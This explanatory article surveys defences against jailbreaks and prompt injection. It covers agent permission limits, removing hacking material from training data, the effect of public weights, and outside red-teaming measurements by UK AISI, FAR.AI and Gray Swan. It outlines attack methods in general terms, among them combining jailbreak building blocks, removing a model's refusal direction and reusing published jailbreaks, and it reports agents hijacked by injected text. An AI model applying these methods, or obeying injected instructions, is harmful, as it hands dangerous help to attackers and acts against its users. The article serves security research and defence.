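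Neither measure suits prompt injection very well, because one successful email may be enough for the attacker. Limits on an agent's permissions are more useful there. OpenAI advises people to use the Atlas agent without logging in to their accounts unless a task requires it, and to give it narrow instructions. An agent without access to the user's email can't send a resignation letter from it, whatever the agent reads on a web page. The agent is also supposed to ask the user to confirm some actions, such as purchases and emails.

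These limits assume that the attacker controls only what the agent reads and can't change the software that enforces them. Confirmation also depends on users reading what they approve, and they may stop reading if the agent asks too often. The main drawback of the limits is inconvenience, since an assistant that isn't allowed to read email can't help with it. If the assistant can both read and send email, an attacker needs only the user's confirmation to have it send the resignation letter.

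### Removing dangerous material from training

An adversarial input can only bring out abilities a model already has. If the cheese chatbot had never learned anything about cheese, no suffix could make it write a good poem about cheese. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried withholding knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights.

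According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed this material from the general data used in the middle of training and from the later reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software within three attempts. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, so it failed twice as often, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

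The effect was modest because the skill didn't come only from material about hacking. Maier notes that nobody had set out to train the model to hack, and that much of the ability came from broad training in programming. Removal may work better for facts that appear in only a few specialised texts. Removal also protects the public only as far as other developers do the same. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test.

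Moonshot had reason not to rely on refusals alone. NIST reported that in tests by British and US government institutes, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Before the model's release, the news site Forkast warned that users could remove any remaining safeguards and run it on machines without any oversight.

### What still works once the weights are public

The defences rest on different assumptions about the attacker, and publishing the weights undermines some of them completely.

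| Defence | What it assumes about the attacker | If the attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Uses attacks similar to those in training | Can run a gradient search, or retrain the model to stop refusing |
| Classifiers and checks on replies | Must go through the developer's system | Can run the model without them |
| Query limits and traffic monitoring | Must search on the developer's service, with few accounts | Can search in private without limit |
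| Permission limits | Controls only text that the agent reads | Can write better injections, but the limits still hold |
| Removal of training data | Can't supply the missing knowledge | Can try to train it back in, at some cost |

Adversarial training puts the robustness in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the protection. But this helps only against attackers who don't change the weights. Removing the refusal direction from the activations, for example, requires no search for an input. Knowledge that has been removed from the model is harder to restore, because the attacker has to find the material and pay to train the model on it.

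Publishing a model's weights weakens defences against jailbreaks much more than defences against injections. Someone who downloads a model to get forbidden answers will switch off its classifiers, but someone who uses it to sort their email wants injections to fail, so they have good reason to keep the classifiers and limit what the assistant may do. They need those limits more than the user of a closed model does, because an attacker can download the same model and test attacks on an exact copy.

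## Outside tests of deployed systems

A developer can test each of its defences separately. Outsiders usually see only whether a prompt got an answer, so they test the whole product, including its safety training, its filters and anything else the company has added. However, they can apply the same method to competing companies' products. Outside testers report their results in different units. Some use hours of expert work, some use dollars, and others use the share of attempts that succeed.

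### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading AI systems since November 2023. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks that make a system answer forbidden questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. According to UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they tested.

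They also recorded how long this took. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one leading system, but more than 7 hours to invent a new jailbreak for another released six months later. That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it comes from a single pair of systems and from biological misuse, which is among the best-defended subjects. The gap would probably have been smaller if the first system's developer had fixed the known weakness.

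Progress elsewhere was much more limited. Testers could still break some very recent systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks. A system that resisted questions about biological weapons for hours could be much easier to break on another subject, and systems with public weights could be broken quickly. UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort each company put into its defences. It found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks from a public contest.

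Expert time is a natural measure for a defender who wants to know how much skill and patience an attacker needs. But the result is hard to reproduce, because few people can do this work and another expert might be luckier or know a different trick.

### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, eliminated most of the human skill needed for the measurement by using a program to combine the building blocks of jailbreaks automatically. For its July 2026 leaderboard, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 of these building blocks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. They consist of 23 ways to frame a request, 21 additions, 17 changes of format and 6 fixed follow-up messages.

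The number of combinations grows quickly. A tester who wants the weather assistant to mention a mango could make 12 attacks from three audiences for the report, two forms (prose and verse) and two follow-up questions. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks make more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

They tried all 1,500 attacks on four models, using requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they tested in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on the domain's full set of 72 requests and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 of them. The first stage alone took 240,000 attempts, and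 FAR.AI puts the total at several hundred thousand prompts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If that sample was representative, several million of the 100 million possible combinations would work, and blocking the known ones individually would achieve little. The expert's choices succeeded 77% of the time. They mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, since each model was weakest on nearly the same subjects in both sets.

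*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim, that $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The researchers found no jailbreak that was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The cost for cyber threats alone was $24.

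The cost per jailbreak can be lower in one domain than overall because an attack that works in several domains counts only once in the overall figure. Suppose testing a batch of attacks costs $20 in each of five domains, or $100 in total, and five of the attacks work in all five. The cost per jailbreak is then $20 overall but $4 in each domain.

### What the prices mean

Unlike the $58, the $14,000 is an estimated minimum. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers calculated the least that one would probably cost if it exists. Even after 1,000 failures, the success rate could be about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 attacks would all fail about 5% of the time. About 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could therefore still work. A test with ten times as many failures would raise the minimum cost about tenfold without any change to the model,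 so the figure partly reflects how much FAR.AI spent on testing.

It is also the cost of one fairly crude method. An expert who charges $200 an hour would cost $1,400 for seven hours. Nobody knows whether that would be enough time for either of these models, but a skilled attacker wouldn't choose random combinations if a cheaper method were available. The low figure, $58, applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues consider the costs meaningful for comparing models, but not as estimates of what an attacker without the software would pay. A dollar cost also falls when a company charges less for its model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

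More importantly, the program did not search for attacks by using a model's replies to improve them. The researchers left out every method that does this, including GCG and searches that need only text replies, because running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. UK AISI had already reported an automated attack in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were poorly defended, but much weaker evidence that the other two models were well defended against an attacker who adapts.

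FAR.AI presents the leaderboard as a test of a minimum standard. A model that fails can be broken with techniques that competitors' products already withstand, but one that passes may still have other weaknesses. The test covered only chat, so it doesn't show how the same models behave as agents that read web pages or use tools.

Automated judging affected the results less than in many jailbreak studies, and mostly by undercounting successful attacks. Three automated checks had to agree before a reply counted as a success. FAR.AI team members labelled 600 replies to test this procedure and found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At that rate, false positives would add fewer than two successes in a set of 72 requests, far fewer than the 54 that an attack needs.

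The missed successes matter more, because an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% at the average error rate, below the threshold. In biology, the checks missed about a third of successes, so even an attack that worked every time could easily fail to qualify. The lack of universal biology jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 is therefore less reassuring than it looks, although the same procedure found 10 for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

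A new version also doesn't always have better safeguards. Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. The predecessors of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had none in any domain, so the test couldn't detect whether those companies had improved. Measuring progress among well-defended models would require stronger attacks.

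### A model that refused every direct request

In May 2026, two months before the leaderboard, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request they made directly, but that three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

None of the attacks needed machine-learning expertise. The quickest took an attacker about 15 minutes, because somebody had already published it on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without changes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while under attack, so its answers were not just superficially compliant.

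FAR.AI later took advantage of this weakness, using a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft requests for the leaderboard. Experts reviewed the more technical half of the requests.

The researchers attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter against a published jailbreak, though it can't add one to copies that people have downloaded. Timm and colleagues expected public jailbreaks to work less well if copied word for word, since companies usually block the ones that circulate widely, so they adapted the ideas instead. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro result shows that not every company blocks them, and an attacker has no reason to run a search against a model that a published jailbreak already breaks.

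### Shares of attempts in open contests

Contests measure how often a large crowd of attackers succeeds. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run them since September 2024 on a platform called the Arena. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, helped develop GCG. NIST considers such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which people attacked agents built on 22 models. They made 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 60,000 policy violations, a success rate of about 3.3%. In a later contest on prompt injections that the user wouldn't notice, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

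Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a prompt-injection contest that offered $300,000 in prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest. Contestants attacked agents in simulated environments, and new scenarios appeared every week until early November.

Fredrikson told Kahn that people in the first contest often broke Chinese open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants usually succeeded within about a day. He said companies have since made their models considerably more robust. The targets are also agents now, and setting up an attack on one takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best contestant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson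 said fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work.

Success rates are hard to compare over time, since a rate can fall because the models improved or because fewer good attackers took part. According to Gray Swan's public record of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, and 2.8% of these broke a model. The rate in the 2025 contest was similar, at 3.3%, but the two contests used different models and tasks, so the figures can't settle whether models had become harder to break.

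Comparisons are safer within a single contest, because the models face the same participants in the same weeks. In November, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. If every attempt had the same independent probability of success, an attacker would need about 231 attempts for a 50% chance of breaking the first model and 6 for the second. But attempts are far from independent. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything, so a typical beginner would need many more attempts than these estimates, and a skilled attacker would need fewer.

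Gray Swan also runs its own tests on new models, using fixed sets of requests that it keeps private. On chemical weapons, the chance that a single attempt succeeded was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. On biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%. A model can have success rates like these and still have no universal jailbreaks on a leaderboard. Suppose 100 attacks each work on a different 2 of 100 requests. The success rate is 2%, yet no attack works on close to 75% of the requests. The single-attempt success rate is the relevant measure for someone who needs one answer, while the number of universal jailbreaks matters more to someone who needs many answers in a row.

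Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and UK AISI works with the leading companies too. These arrangements help developers fix weaknesses before the public learns of them, but they make the testers less independent than complete outsiders.

### Testers and criminals

These testers choose their own attacks, so their results can't show how often criminals use automated search. Real attackers might use FAR.AI's random combinations often or almost never. A count would have to come from the companies' records or police investigations, and both would miss attackers who run an open model at home.

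There is some reason to expect attackers to favor simpler methods where those still work, since a person who can copy a jailbreak from social media in 15 minutes gains little from hours of computation. Search becomes worthwhile against better-defended systems, where a success is also worth most to a serious attacker. FAR.AI fears that attackers refused by one of these systems will instead try another model, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends heavily on the weakest capable model attackers can access.

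The argument is strongest when the weakly defended model is about as capable as the well-defended one. If the best-defended model can do something that no other model can, its safeguards still limit misuse of that ability until competitors catch up. UK AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. The protection is temporary because the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly.

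### Severity and release decisions

A jailbreak's price and success rate don't measure how much harm it would allow. A cheap jailbreak that gives information found in any textbook may matter less than an expensive one that gives an amateur expert-level help. FAR.AI checked that answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were correct.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale meant to capture more of this. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use, so one that took months to find could still be severe if anyone can paste it into a chat window. FAR.AI's cost of discovery would not reflect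 this, since an attacker who receives a finished jailbreak doesn't have to search for it.

Companies have begun to delay model releases until their safeguards are ready. FAR.AI's announcement mentions a leading developer that had delayed a launch until it could add stronger safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader measure in an essay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

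FAR.AI's test in July found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it covered only known techniques and a model already on the market. The same jailbreak is also more dangerous in a more capable model, because it gives the attacker access to more capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that whether an AI system can be misused depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. He also proposes that the law require testing and auditing.

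One advantage of delaying a model's release over using a filter is that no search can get past the delay. Until the release, outsiders can't attack the model, even with adversarial inputs found on other models. But a delay gives the company extra time only while competitors offer nothing comparable, and the company gives up revenue while it waits.
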